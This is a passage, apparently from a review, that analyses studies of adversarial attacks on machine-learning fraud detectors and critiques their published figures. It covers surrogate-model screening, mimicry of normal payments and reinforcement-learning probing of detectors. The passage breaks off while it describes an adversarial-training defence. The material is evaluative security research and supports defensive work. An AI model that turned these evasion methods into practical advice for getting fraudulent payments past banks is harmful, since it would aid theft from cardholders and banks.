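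Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report much better transfer in *Foe for Fraud*. They trained logistic regression and a random forest on a public set of 284,807 European card payments from 2013, 492 of which were frauds. Their gradient method shifts every feature by the same amount, in whichever direction lowers the fraud score. It cut the share of frauds that logistic regression caught from 92% to 56%. When they gave the random forest the 36 altered frauds that had fooled logistic regression, 34 of them (94%) fooled it too.

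That 94% excludes the frauds on which the attack had already failed. The test set contained about 98 frauds, and logistic regression originally caught about 90. The attack therefore got roughly 38% of those 90 past the random forest. The corresponding Milan figure is 16.1%, so the gap between the two studies is smaller than it first appears. The result fits the expectation that a simple surrogate model like logistic regression should transfer better than a neural network, but the two studies also used different data, features and attack methods.

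No cardholder could make the changes that Fok and colleagues describe as subtle. The dataset's publishers had replaced most of the original features with 28 statistical mixtures of them to protect customers. In the paper's printed example, the attack changed each of the 28 by 2.2 and lowered the amount from 19.73 to 17.53. An attacker who controls little besides the amount can't change 28 mixtures independently. The experiment is stronger evidence that two models trained on the same data share weaknesses than that a fraudster could exploit them.

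*Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues, 2021) reports the only one of these experiments to reach a system in live use. The researchers first attacked their own XGBoost classifier for 1,000 German loan applications, treating the risky applications as frauds. Three standard attacks from image recognition failed on every application. The attack software was set to count any risk score below 0.5 as accepted, but the model rejected everything above 0.192, so the attacks stopped too early. Once the researchers supplied the right threshold, all three attacks succeeded every time, even with fields such as the applicant's age and credit history locked.

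The usual notation for an attacker's knowledge has no separate symbol for the threshold, but here knowing it made the difference between a 0% and a 100% success rate. An attacker who doesn't know the threshold can partly compensate by aiming for a much lower score than he thinks he needs. Cartella and colleagues suggest trying this in future tests of attack transfer.

They then prepared 44 altered frauds on a surrogate model and submitted them to a production system, which they don't identify for security reasons. The system gave 35 of the 44 a lower risk score than the original fraud, but the score seldom fell far enough, and only six (13.6%) were accepted. With so few payments, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be between 6% and 27%. The researchers assumed the attacker had access to the training data, so they did not test an attacker with no inside knowledge.

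### Estimating which customers a detector protects worst

Attackers can also use a surrogate model to compare customers, as Doytshman and colleagues showed in *FRAUDability* with data from an online shopping platform. They inserted artificial frauds into the payment histories of a group of customers and recorded how much money would have passed the surrogate model. They then trained a second model to predict this amount from a summary of a customer's past payments, so they could rank customers whose data the surrogate model had never processed.

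In a test of the ranking, an attacker who gave his frauds random features stole 166% more from the 100 customers with the worst predicted protection than from customers chosen at random. When he prepared the frauds with a gradient method, the difference was only 30%. That method alone kept 92% to 98% of frauds undetected, which left less room for improvement. Information about customers therefore helped an attacker less when he already had a good way of preparing payments.

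The gradient method in *FRAUDability* changed only details a buyer can choose, such as the amount and the type of item, and its success rate was far above the 16.1% in Milan. But the detectors in *FRAUDability* worked without fraud labels, and an attack that gets past them may not get past a random forest trained on known frauds. A platform can use the ranking to protect the customers whom the detector protects worst. Doytshman and colleagues suggest stronger authentication or a lower alarm threshold for them.

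### Imitating normal payments

In a mimicry attack, the attacker makes his payments resemble legitimate ones, which doesn't require any examples of fraud. Carminati, Polino and colleagues tested such an attack on Banksealer in *Security Evaluation of a Banking Fraud Analysis System* (2018), using about 719,000 transfers by 93,000 customers of a large Italian bank.

Banksealer judges a payment in two main ways. It multiplies the amount by a measure of how unusual the payment is for that customer, and ranks all payments by the result. It also tracks each customer's total spending and number of payments, and raises an alarm when either exceeds the customer's average by more than one standard deviation. The simulated attacker treats both checks as constraints in an optimization problem, stealing as much as possible while keeping the predicted risk of each payment low and the running totals below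 their alarm levels.

The researchers assumed that this attacker knows Banksealer's algorithm, which they had published themselves, and most or all of the customers' normal behaviour. He lacks only the bank's exact customer profiles, so he builds his own approximations, which substitute for the detector's trained parameters and little else.

In one test, the attacker submitted about 100 frauds and tried to place them in the lower half of Banksealer's ranking. Among customers with enough payment history, analysts who reviewed the top 1% of payments would find 19% of these frauds, compared with 81% of a mixture of ordinary frauds. When the test also included customers with little history, these shares fell to 5% and 76%.

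The imitation was still much less convincing than the attacker had expected. For customers with enough history, every fraud he had aimed at the bottom half of the ranking ended up in the top 5%. A bank that could review 5% of its payments would have caught them all, but at 1%, which is closer to what banks can manage, about four in five got through. One possible reason for the high rankings is that he built his profiles a month at a time, while Banksealer's covered seven months.

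The attack worked best against the running totals. These hardly separated the frauds from legitimate payments, because three of the attacker's four constraints kept him below their alarm levels. He could estimate an alarm level well from one customer's payments and a known formula, whereas a position in the ranking also depends on everyone else's payments that month, which he couldn't observe.

In another test he submitted about 10,000 frauds, and Banksealer placed only 4% of them in the top 1% of its ranking. The main limit was the analysts' time, because the top 1% contained only about 600 payments, 82% of which were frauds. Banksealer's detection rate of 85% in the same test assumes that analysts review as many payments as there are frauds.

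Lunghi and colleagues simulated a much cruder form of imitation as a baseline for their own attack. The attacker has 1,000 unlabelled payments and no information about individual customers. He fits a statistical distribution to these payments and draws random values from it for the features he controls. On simulated card payments, the best version of this attack passed a random forest 85% of the time and a neural network 90% of the time when the attacker controlled every feature. When he could not control the features computed from the customer's and the terminal's history, the rates fell to 26% and 33%.

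Fitting the distribution to the entire training set instead of 1,000 payments changed the attacker's success rate by at most three percentage points, so a leak of 1,000 payments would have helped him nearly as much as a leak of the full set. This result applies only to this way of using the data, and an attacker with a surrogate model might well make better use of the full set.

### Learning from accepted and refused payments

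An attacker with no payment data can learn from the detector's decisions, as many attacks on image classifiers do. The Boundary Attack, for example, starts with any picture that the model misclassifies. It then alters that picture step by step along the border between the two classes, checking the model's decision each time, until it looks as much as possible like a chosen picture that the model classifies correctly.

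Lunghi and colleagues give two reasons why the Boundary Attack is poorly suited to payment fraud. It needs about the same number of queries every time, so the attacker gains nothing from experience. It also uses those queries to make the result resemble the original, which is unnecessary for fraud. If one attack took 1,000 queries and the bank refused half of them, blocking the card each time, the attacker would lose 500 cards while preparing a single payment. Cartella and colleagues ran the attack on a surrogate model, where queries don't get cards blocked.

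The attack in *FRAUD-RLA* learns while committing fraud. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually favours the actions that earned them. Each fraud is a complete task with a single action, rather than one move in a longer game, because the next attempt uses another card with its own history.

With *x*_c for the features that the attacker controls, *x*ₖ for those he knows but can't change and *x*ᵤ for those he doesn't know, each attempt runs as follows:

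1. The attacker sees *x*ₖ.
2. A small neural network turns *x*ₖ into a probability distribution over the features he controls, and he draws *x*_c from it.
3. The detector evaluates the whole payment, including *x*ᵤ, and accepts or blocks it.
4. The attacker receives a reward of 1 if the payment passes and 0 if it doesn't, and the network adjusts its distribution accordingly.

The attacker wants the largest total reward over a limited number of attempts. A wide distribution helps him find new kinds of payment that pass, but more attempts fail, while a narrow one repeats what has already worked and may miss something better. The network learns the distribution's centre and width, and which features should rise and fall together.

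Lunghi and colleagues tested this on simulated card payments and on a public set of real ones, which Fok and colleagues also used. The detector was either a random forest or a neural network, and a simple rule also refused any payment with a feature among the 10% most extreme values in the training data. The success rates in the table are averages over all attempts up to that point. The last column gives the best result for the crude imitation attack, using either 1,000 payments or the full training set.

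| Data and features outside the attacker's control | Detector | First 300 frauds | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated: none | Random forest | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Simulated: none | Neural network | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Simulated: customer features unknown | Random forest | 32% | 57% | 74% | 66% |
| Simulated: customer features unknown | Neural network | 79% | 90% | 92% | 75% |
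| Simulated: customer and terminal features unknown | Random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Simulated: customer and terminal features unknown | Neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |
| Real: none | Random forest | 87% | 90% | 91% | 99% |
| Real: none | Neural network | 87% | 90% | 93% | 94% |
| Real: half unknown | Random forest | 76% | 86% | 89% | 71% |
| Real: half unknown | Neural network | 88% | 92% | 95% | 41% |
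| Real: half unknown, a quarter known but fixed | Random forest | 46% | 57% | 64% | 34% |
| Real: half unknown, a quarter known but fixed | Neural network | 88% | 94% | 96% | 26% |

The averages include the attacker's early attempts, which fail more often because he is still learning. In the first row, 255 of his first 300 frauds fail, and by the end of 4,000 attempts he has had 1,000 failures. His last 3,000 attempts succeed about 88% of the time, slightly more often than imitation, but he needs a large supply of cards to reach that rate. An attacker with only 300 cards would do far better against this detector by imitating genuine payments, if he had 1,000 of them to copy. He fails much less while learning against the neural network, where 72% of his first 300 frauds pass.

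On the simulated payments, the random forest caught 82% of ordinary frauds and the neural network caught 81%. But when the attacker couldn't see or control the customer and terminal features, he got 28% of his frauds past the forest and 97% past the neural network. The forest already missed 18% of ordinary frauds, so he had learned very little about evading it from 4,000 attempts.

The gap was even wider on artificial problems that the researchers generated at varying levels of difficulty. On the easiest, both detectors classified ordinary cases almost perfectly. An attacker who controlled a quarter of the features, knew another quarter and didn't know the rest succeeded in 3% of attempts against the forest and 96% against the neural network. On the hardest, where the classes overlapped, the rates were 61% and 87%. A bank can't tell from its model's ordinary detection rate how well the model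 will resist an attacker who learns.

The attack on the neural network often works better when the attacker controls fewer features. On the simulated payments, the success rate rises from 89% with full control to 97% when the attacker controls neither the customer nor the terminal features. An attacker with full control could in principle do at least as well, so the difference comes from how the program learns. With fewer features to set, the program probably has less to search through and fewer chances of choosing an extreme value that the rule rejects.

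In the tests on real payments, controlling more features seemed to help an attacker far more than knowing more features he couldn't change. Against the random forest, an attacker who controlled a quarter of the features and knew another quarter had a success rate of 64% over 4,000 frauds. If he knew another half instead, the rate was 69%. If he controlled half of the features, it was 89% or 90%, whether or not he knew the other half. On the simulated payments, knowing the features he couldn't change made practically no difference, because the program that generated the data created customers and terminals independently. The researchers call for more tests before anyone relies on the effect. They had to assign the real dataset's features to the three groups at random, since its publishers had removed their meaning.

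The simulation makes the attacker's task easier in several ways. He learns immediately and with certainty whether each payment has passed, he can submit payments as fast as he likes, and the detector stays the same through all 4,000 attempts. Lunghi and colleagues acknowledge that the attack doesn't handle features with categories instead of numbers, and they don't regard it as an immediate threat to any real system. The reward also doesn't depend on the amount. A payment of 5 euros counts as much as one of 5,000, so an attack whose payments pass 97% of the time might still steal very little.

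## Money taken from fixed detectors at four levels of knowledge

In a 2020 study, Carminati and colleagues measured how much money, in euros, the screening attack stole at four levels of knowledge. They tested it against six detectors, none of which retrained during the attack. They concluded that partial knowledge of a detector adds little and that only complete knowledge makes a large difference. A recount of their results broadly supports the first claim. The second needs qualification because in four cases the attacker with complete knowledge stole less than the attacker with none.

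### How the experiment worked

The researchers trained the detectors on payments from October 2014 to January 2015 and attacked them in February. Artificial frauds made up about 1% of the data. Some imitated a criminal who pays from his own device with stolen credentials, and others imitated malware that takes over a transfer on the victim's device. The researchers varied the total amount, the number of payments and the length of each attack.

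At each level of knowledge, the attacker screened his candidate frauds with a different surrogate model.

| Level | Surrogate model | Training payments | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Random forest, 200 trees up to 14 levels deep | 2012–13 | The attacker's guess |
| Black-box with data | Random forest, 500 trees up to 8 levels deep | 2014–15 | The same guess |
| Gray-box | Random forest, 200 trees (100 against active learning) up to 14 levels deep | 2012–13 | The detector's own |
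| White-box | Exact copy of the detector | 2014–15 | The detector's own |

The black-box attacker used one surrogate model against all six detectors, while the white-box attacker had a copy of each. The researchers did not run a gray-box attack on Banksealer, the partner bank's own system, so there were 23 pairings of attacker and detector. They tested each pairing in three scenarios, choosing victims at random from customers who had made at least five payments. They repeated every experiment ten times and published the averages. Each detector flagged the top 1% of payments.

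All three scenarios start from 1,600 planned frauds. In Scenario 1 the attacker plans 20 frauds of 2,500 euros against each of 80 customers, in Scenario 2 the attacker plans 10 of 10,000 euros against each of 160, and in Scenario 3 the attacker plans 5 of 15,000 euros against each of 320. The planned totals are 4 million, 16 million and 24 million euros, although the researchers say they chose these numbers to keep the total amount the same. Takings in raw euros therefore can't be compared across scenarios.

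Comparing euro amounts across scenarios can mislead because the planned totals differ so much. The black-box attacker took 0.65 million euros from the random forest in Scenario 1 and 8.08 million in Scenario 3, about twelve times as much, but his share of the planned total only roughly doubled, from 16% to 34%. The researchers call Scenario 3 the best one for the black-box attacker. Measured by share, this holds against five of the six detectors. The exception is Banksealer, against which he took 54% of the planned total in Scenario 1 and 49% in Scenario 3.

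The paper's list of which surrogate model attacked which detector mistakenly swaps the labels of XGBoost and logistic regression, which could also confuse anyone who checks these figures. The figures here follow the paper's model descriptions and results, which agree with each other.

### What each attacker took in Scenario 3

The table gives the money stolen in Scenario 3, in millions of euros out of a planned 24 million.

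| Detector | Black-box | Black-box with data | Gray-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 8.08 | 6.33 | 8.27 | 7.70 |
| Neural network | 13.95 | 11.65 | 14.63 | 18.24 |
| XGBoost | 13.38 | 10.50 | 14.06 | 17.57 |
| Logistic regression | 16.19 | 13.78 | 16.41 | 23.20 |
| Active learning | 11.77 | 8.65 | 11.78 | 6.65 |
| Banksealer | 11.67 | 9.50 | – | 5.28 |

The bank's choice of detector often mattered more than the attacker's knowledge. The black-box attacker took twice as much from logistic regression as from the random forest. Against the random forest, the most successful of the four attackers took only 31% more than the least successful. Carminati and colleagues tell banks that the choice of detector is crucial for limiting losses. The random forest also raised the fewest false alarms before the attack. In validation, 71% of the payments it flagged were frauds, compared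 with 34% for logistic regression and 8.5% for Banksealer.

But no detector was best in every scenario. In Scenario 1 the active-learning system lost the least to the black-box attacker, 0.34 million euros, and caught at least one of his frauds on every account. In Scenario 3 it caught him on only 36% of accounts and lost almost 12 million euros. The random forest caught him on 93% of accounts in Scenario 1 and 68% in Scenario 3. A bank that had tested its detectors only in Scenario 1 would have chosen the active-learning system and lost 3.7 million euros more in Scenario 3 than with the random forest.

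### Does partial knowledge add little?

Carminati and colleagues say in their abstract that more knowledge does not significantly raise the attack's success "except for the full knowledge scenario". Their main example is the neural network, against which the black-box attacker's evasion rates were 85%, 89% and 88% in the three scenarios and the gray-box attacker's were 88%, 85% and 93%. They add that the amount of money stolen doesn't increase much either. The paper doesn't support "significantly" with a statistical test or report how much the results varied over the ten runs.

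Comparing the money stolen for every detector and scenario gives a fuller picture. Each row of the table compares one attacker's takings with another's.

| Comparison | Cases in which the first took more | Cases in which he took less | Median difference | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray-box with black-box | 14 | 1 | +6% | −3% to +60% |
| Black-box with data with plain black-box | 10 | 8 | +1% | −27% to +34% |
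| White-box with black-box | 14 | 4 | +71% | −55% to +253% |
| White-box with black-box with data | 15 | 3 | +64% | −47% to +194% |
| White-box with gray-box | 13 | 2 | +50% | −44% to +140% |

Knowing the features helped the attacker almost every time, but usually only a little. In Scenario 3, the gray-box attacker took 187,000 euros more from the random forest than the black-box attacker, which is equivalent to about twelve extra frauds out of 1,600 planned. He took 2,660 euros more from the active-learning system, which is less than the value of a single fraud. The gain was large only against active learning in Scenarios 1 and 2, where he took 47% and 60% more.

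The fifteen comparisons probably aren't independent, so winning fourteen of them is not as strong evidence of a real effect as it would otherwise be. In each scenario the black-box attacker has exactly the same injection rate against the first five detectors, which suggests that the researchers tested all five on the same submitted frauds. A draw of victims that happened to favour one attacker could have raised several of that attacker's results together. The fifteen comparisons may therefore provide little more evidence than three would.

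The gray-box attacker also gained in two ways, through a higher evasion rate in Scenarios 1 and 3 and through more attempts in Scenario 2. In Scenarios 1 and 3 he submitted fewer frauds than the black-box attacker. Against active learning in Scenario 1 he submitted 41.7% of his planned frauds instead of 58.5%, but against the other four detectors the drop was under two percentage points in both scenarios. His evasion rate was two to ten percentage points higher, as one would expect if the right features improve a surrogate model's predictions, except against logistic regression in Scenario 1, where both attackers had a rate of 100%. In Scenario 2, against every detector except active learning, he submitted 60.5% of his planned frauds, while the black-box attacker submitted 49.6%. His evasion rate was lower than the black-box attacker's against the random forest (52% vs. 60%), the neural network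 (85% vs. 89%) and XGBoost (73% vs. 84%). He still took more money from these three detectors because he tried more often, although XGBoost caught him on 70% of accounts instead of 49%.

The number of submitted frauds also explains the one case where the gray-box attacker took less than the black-box attacker. Logistic regression stopped almost no fraud in Scenario 1, so the money each attacker took depended almost entirely on how much he submitted. The gray-box attacker submitted 3% less and took 3% less.

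Comparing only the money stolen can also miss a benefit of knowing more about the detector. Against active learning in Scenario 3, the black-box and gray-box attackers took nearly the same amount, but the detector caught the black-box attacker on 36% of accounts and the gray-box attacker on 28%. Over 320 victims, that is about 26 fewer detections for the gray-box attacker. If he loses an account with each detection, knowing the features helped him even though he stole no more.

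Having the detector's training data did not reliably help. The attacker with the data took more than the plain black-box attacker against all six detectors in Scenario 2 and less against all six in Scenario 3. Again, much of the difference came from how many frauds each attacker submitted. The attacker with the data submitted 55.7% of his planned frauds in Scenario 2, compared with about half for the plain black-box attacker, and 59.7% in Scenario 3, compared with about 70%. The gray-box attacker, who has the features instead of the data, took more than the attacker with the data in 12 of 15 cases.

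The data alone may not explain these results, because the data attacker's surrogate forest also had more trees than the other forest, and its trees were much shallower. Shallow trees distinguish less finely between payments, which could have changed both how many frauds he submitted and which ones. The black-box and gray-box attacks are easier to compare. Against four of the five detectors, their surrogate forests had the same number of trees, maximum depth and training payments, and differed only in their features.

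In their 2023 study of detectors that retrain, Paladini and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from gray-box knowledge and cited the 2020 result in support. That description fits the 2020 figures for knowledge of the training data, but the benefit from knowing the features was small and fairly consistent.

The abstract by Carminati and colleagues also gives too narrow a range for the attack's evasion rate. The range is 60% to 100%, depending on the detector, but the detailed results go as low as 45%, for the data attacker against active learning in Scenario 1. The gray-box attacker's rate against the random forest in Scenario 2 was also below 60%, at 52%.

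### Why the white-box attacker sometimes took less

No detector caught any of the white-box attacker's frauds in any scenario. He still took less money than the black-box attacker from the random forest, active learning and Banksealer detectors in Scenario 3, and from Banksealer in Scenario 2.

Three factors determine the takings:

money stolen = planned total × share submitted × share of the submitted money that passes

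The injection rate gives the middle factor exactly, because the attacker plans the same number of frauds against every victim. Against the random forest in Scenario 3, the black-box attacker submitted 69.7% of 24 million euros, or 16.73 million, and 48% of that, or 8.08 million, got through. The reported evasion rate is higher, at 62%, because it is an average over victims. The white-box attacker submitted only 32.2%, or 7.73 million, so he would have taken less than the black-box attacker even if all of it got through.

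The black-box attacker submitted about 1,115 frauds and got about 539 through. The white-box attacker submitted about 515. The other three cases follow the same pattern.

| Detector and scenario | Black-box: submitted | Black-box: stolen | White-box: submitted | White-box: stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, Scenario 3 | €16.73m | €8.08m | €7.73m | €7.70m |
| Active learning, Scenario 3 | €16.73m | €11.77m | €6.67m | €6.65m |
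| Banksealer, Scenario 3 | €17.04m | €11.67m | €5.28m | €5.28m |
| Banksealer, Scenario 2 | €8.00m | €5.72m | €3.52m | €3.52m |

The white-box attacker submitted so little because the researchers had set him a different goal. They report that they achieved the perfect record by "conservatively tuning the Injection Rate", which means he dropped any fraud with a noticeable chance of failing, including some that would have passed.

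The attacker wouldn't have needed this caution if he'd had an exact copy of the detector and known its threshold, since he could have submitted every payment the copy passed. Carminati and colleagues don't explain why the tuning was necessary. The threshold is a likely reason, because it depended on the month's other payments and a copy of the model alone wouldn't reveal it.

The paper describes the white-box result as an upper bound and the white-box attacker as one who steals the maximum without ever being detected. The second description is closer to what was measured, which is the amount an attacker steals while avoiding every detection. That amount is not an upper bound on the money stolen, because the white-box attacker knew everything the black-box attack requires and could have run that attack instead, with the same risk of being caught.

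The distinction matters to a bank that uses such a test to estimate its worst loss. The white-box attacker took 6.65 million euros from active learning in Scenario 3, but the gray-box attacker took 11.78 million from the same detector. Carminati and colleagues treat the white-box results as worst losses when they say the bound on losses with the random forest is about a third of the bound with logistic regression. That ratio is right for the white-box attacker, who took 7.70 million from the random forest and 23.20 million from logistic regression. For the gray-box attacker it is about a half, because he took more than the supposed bound from the random forest and much less from logistic regression.

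Whether the white-box attacker was worse off depends on how much each detection costs an attacker. In Scenario 3, the random forest caught the black-box attacker on 68% of 320 accounts, or about 218, and he took 384,000 euros more than the white-box attacker. If each of those detections cost him more than about 1,800 euros, the white-box attacker came out ahead. In the other three cases, a detection would have to cost between about 45,000 and 77,000 euros for the white-box attacker to break even. For an attacker who cares about money and can tolerate being caught, the tuning therefore cost little per avoided detection against the random forest, but far more against active learning and Banksealer.

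Banksealer shows the most abrupt change. The white-box attacker submitted 97.3% of his planned frauds in Scenario 1 but only 22% in Scenarios 2 and 3. The risk score that Carminati and colleagues described in 2018 is proportional to the amount, so a payment of 10,000 euros scores four times as high as an equally unusual one of 2,500 euros, and a cautious attacker would have to drop many more of the larger payments. The amount can't be the whole explanation, because the attacker submitted 22% of his planned frauds at both 10,000 and 15,000 euros.

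### Problems with the published figures

The reported takings and evasion rates don't always agree. In Scenario 1, the black-box attacker submitted frauds worth 2.34 million euros to the active-learning system and stole 0.34 million. The detector must have stopped the other 2 million, half of everything he had planned, or an average of ten frauds per victim. No victim faced more than 20, so on average the detector must have caught at least half of the frauds submitted against each victim. The evasion rate therefore can't exceed 50%, but the paper reports 54%. For the random forest in the same scenario, the maximum possible rate is 58%, but the paper reports 63%.

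The researchers may have stopped counting a victim's losses once the detector had caught one fraud, although their definition of money stolen contains no such rule. Such a rule would lower the totals for every attacker except the white-box one, who was never caught. The recount would overstate the white-box attacker's lead in the cases where he took more, but the finding that he took less in four cases would still hold.

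The 1% limit may also have favoured attackers who submitted many frauds. The paper doesn't give the number of payments in February, but the newer dataset has about 471,000 over five months, or 94,000 a month. If February was an average month and the researchers applied the limit to that month, each detector could flag only about 950 payments. The white-box attacker's 515 frauds in Scenario 3 were well below that limit, but the black-box attacker submitted about 1,115. Even a detector that ranked every fraud above every legitimate payment would therefore have let about 160 of his through, worth 2.4 million euros. That is far more than the 0.38 million euros by which he beat the white-box attacker against the random forest.

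### The attacker nobody tested

The black-box, gray-box and data attackers fill three cells of a two-by-two design. These are the takings from the random forest in Scenario 3:

| Surrogate's training payments | Guessed features | Detector's features |
|---|---|---|
| Older payments | €8.08m | €8.27m |
| Detector's training payments | €6.33m | Not tested |

The empty cell is for an attacker who has both the data and the features but doesn't know the algorithm. The researchers tested each kind of knowledge separately, found little benefit from either, and next tested an attacker who has both and also knows the algorithm and parameters. They limit their claim to "isolated" knowledge of the data or the features, which they say brings no significant advantage.

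Recent payments and the right features might be worth much more together than apart, because each may be of limited use without the other. If their effects were merely additive, the missing attacker, who has both, would get about 6.5 million euros past the random forest. If they reinforce each other, he could take far more, and the claim that partial knowledge adds little would be wrong for him.

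The missing attacker's results would also show how much of the white-box attacker's lead comes from knowing the algorithm and its parameters. Against the neural network in Scenario 3, that lead over the gray-box attacker was 3.6 million euros. The random forest would be the least informative target, because the missing attacker would guess a random forest, as the others do, and unknowingly build a surrogate model that is close to a copy of the detector. Against the neural network, XGBoost or logistic regression, he would be wrong only about the algorithm.

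A fair test would also have to hold the attackers' caution constant. Injection rates ranged from 22% to 99.5%, and the paper doesn't report how the less informed attackers set their thresholds. If every attacker submitted the same number of frauds, differences in takings would show whose surrogate model chose frauds best. Alternatively, the test could vary each attacker's threshold and report the money stolen at each detection rate. The white-box attacker's 7.70 million could then be compared with the black-box attacker's takings at a detection rate near zero.

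### What the black-box attacker already had

The black-box attacker's surrogate model was trained on familiar kinds of fraud and on payments from the same banking group. This probably makes the other levels of knowledge look less valuable, because they are compared with an attacker who already has much of what an outsider lacks. The data attacker, for example, gained only newer payments from a bank whose customers were already in the surrogate's training data. If the black-box attacker had trained on another bank's payments and on different kinds of fraud, access to the target's own data might have been worth far more than the median of 1% in the recount. The researchers suggest repeating the experiment with data from two or more banks.

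## What knowledge is worth when the detector keeps retraining

The detectors in the 2020 experiment stayed the same throughout the attack. In practice, a bank retrains its detector every week or two on data that include any frauds it missed, so an attacker who gets one payment through may find the next one easier. Paladini and colleagues simulated such an attack over eight weeks at three levels of knowledge. The gray-box attacker took only 3% more money than the black-box attacker, while the white-box attacker took 2.8 times as much as the black-box attacker.

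### How a missed fraud helps the next one

In each round of the attack, the attacker screens candidate frauds with a surrogate model, as in 2020, but he now revises any that it rejects and tests them again. He gives up on a candidate only when it would bring in too little to be worth submitting. If the bank's detector flags even one of the payments he submits, the bank freezes the account and he can't return to that victim. If they all pass, he waits for the bank to retrain the detector and then starts another round with larger sums.

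A fraud that passes helps the attacker in two ways. The bank records it as a legitimate payment, which poisons the training data for the next version of the model. The payment also enters the customer's history and immediately changes her aggregated features, even if the bank never retrains the model. For the customer in the earlier example, a payment of 900 euros was four standard deviations above her thirty-day mean. After it goes through, the mean rises from 200 to 340 euros and the standard deviation from 175 to 321, so a second payment of 900 euros would be only 1.7 standard deviations above the mean.

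The experiments can't separate these two effects, because none of them includes a detector that stays fixed or one that retrains on corrected labels. There are reasons to doubt that poisoning had the larger effect. The published poisoning rates correspond to about 55 to 200 missed frauds in a dataset of 476,000 payments, which also contained some 4,850 correctly labelled frauds. The detectors gave recent payments only moderately more weight, since a four-month-old payment still counted about half as much as a new one. Retraining every week instead of every two weeks also made no substantial difference, except that the white-box attacker took between 729,000 and 914,000 euros from the neural network when it retrained weekly, and between 461,000 and 555,000 when it retrained every two weeks.

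### Six suspicious detectors

The researchers attacked logistic regression, a support vector machine (SVM), a random forest, a neural network, XGBoost and an active-learning system. Each simulation had 30 random victims with different spending habits. The attacker followed a conservative, medium or greedy strategy, and greedier strategies increased the sums faster. Every published figure is an average of three simulations, and the detailed tables cover only detectors that retrained every two weeks.

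The researchers tuned these detectors as if one missed fraud cost the bank as much as roughly a hundred false alarms. The detectors therefore flagged between 4.4% and 9.4% of legitimate payments, while those of 2020 flagged only 1% of all payments. The attackers also had far fewer victims than in 2020, so the sums below are smaller and can't be compared with the earlier ones.

### What each attacker took

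The table gives the money stolen from each detector, averaged over the three strategies.

| Detector | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box | Gray-box compared with black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | €52,816 | €57,134 | €273,515 | +8% |
| Random forest | €54,713 | €81,419 | €294,380 | +49% |
| XGBoost | €186,672 | €158,272 | €424,275 | −15% |
| Logistic regression | €256,465 | €316,035 | €672,924 | +23% |
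| Neural network | €266,840 | €276,341 | €501,632 | +4% |
| SVM | €290,799 | €250,878 | €920,223 | −14% |
| Average of all six | €184,718 | €190,013 | €514,492 | +3% |

The gray-box attacker took more than the black-box attacker in 11 of the 18 pairings of a detector with a strategy, and the white-box attacker took more than either in all 18. Paladini and colleagues conclude that gray-box knowledge brings no consistent benefit.

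The paper singles out the random forest as an exception, because the gray-box attacker did better against it under every strategy. The attacker's takings rose from 65,107 to 105,473 euros under the greedy strategy, from 57,037 to 64,698 under the medium one and from 41,995 to 74,085 under the conservative one. Against XGBoost, takings under the greedy strategy fell from 264,530 to 190,480 euros. That is surprising, because the attacker's surrogate was also an XGBoost model and used the bank's features, so it should have been closer to the detector than in any other gray-box attack.

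The choice of detector again mattered about as much as the attacker's knowledge. The white-box attacker took 274,000 euros from the active-learning system, close to what the black-box attacker took from the neural network or the SVM.

No detector caught the white-box attacker. On average he got about 150 frauds through, worth 3,400 euros each, while the black-box attacker got 88 through, worth 2,100 euros each. Both differences probably arise because the white-box attacker kept access to his victims' accounts for longer. The detectors caught the black-box attacker on 71% of his victims' accounts, so he kept access to only about nine of the 30 for the full eight weeks, by which time the individual frauds were larger.

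This also suggests why full knowledge always brought in more money here but not in the 2020 study, where the very cautious white-box attacker sometimes stole less than attackers who took more risks. Here a single detection ends all further income from that account, so caution increases the amount stolen. Against the random forest, the white-box attacker's copy of the detector passed only about 2% of his candidate frauds, while the black-box attacker's surrogate passed 9% to 13%, yet the white-box attacker stole more than five times as much.

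### Why knowing the features added so little

The black-box attacker in this study knew almost as much as the gray-box attacker. He computed his aggregated features in the same way as the bank and selected the 25 that worked best for his surrogate model on older payments. In the published feature lists, 23 of those 25 also appear among the XGBoost detector's 33 features. The neural network used 22 of the attacker's 25, the random forest and the active-learning system 21 each, the SVM 19 and logistic regression 18. If he had learned the bank's list, he would therefore have replaced a few features and added some others, mostly variations on sums and averages he already had.

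This overlap doesn't fully explain the results. If it did, the gray-box attacker should have gained most against the detectors that shared the fewest features with the surrogate. That fits logistic regression, where he took 23% more, but not the SVM, where he took 14% less. Switching to the bank's features may also have hurt the gray-box attacker, because the bank had selected them for a different algorithm from his, whereas the black-box attacker used features that suited his own.

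In the published tables, knowing the retraining schedule gave the gray-box attacker no advantage, because the black-box attacker's guess of two weeks was always correct.

Much of the remaining difference is probably chance. Each simulation has only 30 victims, so a few of them can decide the result. Over the three simulations in the XGBoost case above, the detector never caught the black-box attacker on 26 of his 90 victims' accounts, compared with 21 of 90 for the gray-box attacker. That difference of five victims could easily be chance, and it may account for much of the 74,000-euro gap between the two attackers.

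The study contains a rough check on this. The researchers also tested two existing defences that try to remove unusual payments from the training data. One uses one-time sampling and the other uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reconstruct normal payments. Neither helped consistently, since the attacker's payments weren't unusual. The takings still rose and fell, which the researchers attribute to the choice of victims. If they are right, these tests nearly repeat the main experiment with new victims. The table gives averages over all six detectors and three strategies.

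| Detectors | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box | Gray-box compared with black-box | White-box as a multiple of black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | €184,718 | €190,013 | €514,492 | +3% | 2.8 |
| One-time sampling | €206,076 | €199,482 | €512,453 | −3% | 2.5 |
| Autoencoder | €178,596 | €173,918 | €544,028 | −3% | 3.0 |

The white-box attacker has a large advantage in all three rows, while the gray-box attacker's small advantage becomes a small disadvantage in two of them. The exception is the random forest, but even there the gray-box attacker took less than the black-box attacker when the autoencoder was in place (55,604 euros against 79,861).

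These results are good evidence that knowing the bank's exact feature list helps an attacker little if they already have a similar one. They can't show how much it would help an attacker who had to guess the features from scratch.

### Retraining on artificial frauds

Paladini and colleagues also designed a defence, which adapts a technique called adversarial training. The idea behind the technique is to generate examples of the attack in advance and train the model to recognize them. Each time the bank retrains its detector, it takes these steps:

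1. It trains the model as usual.
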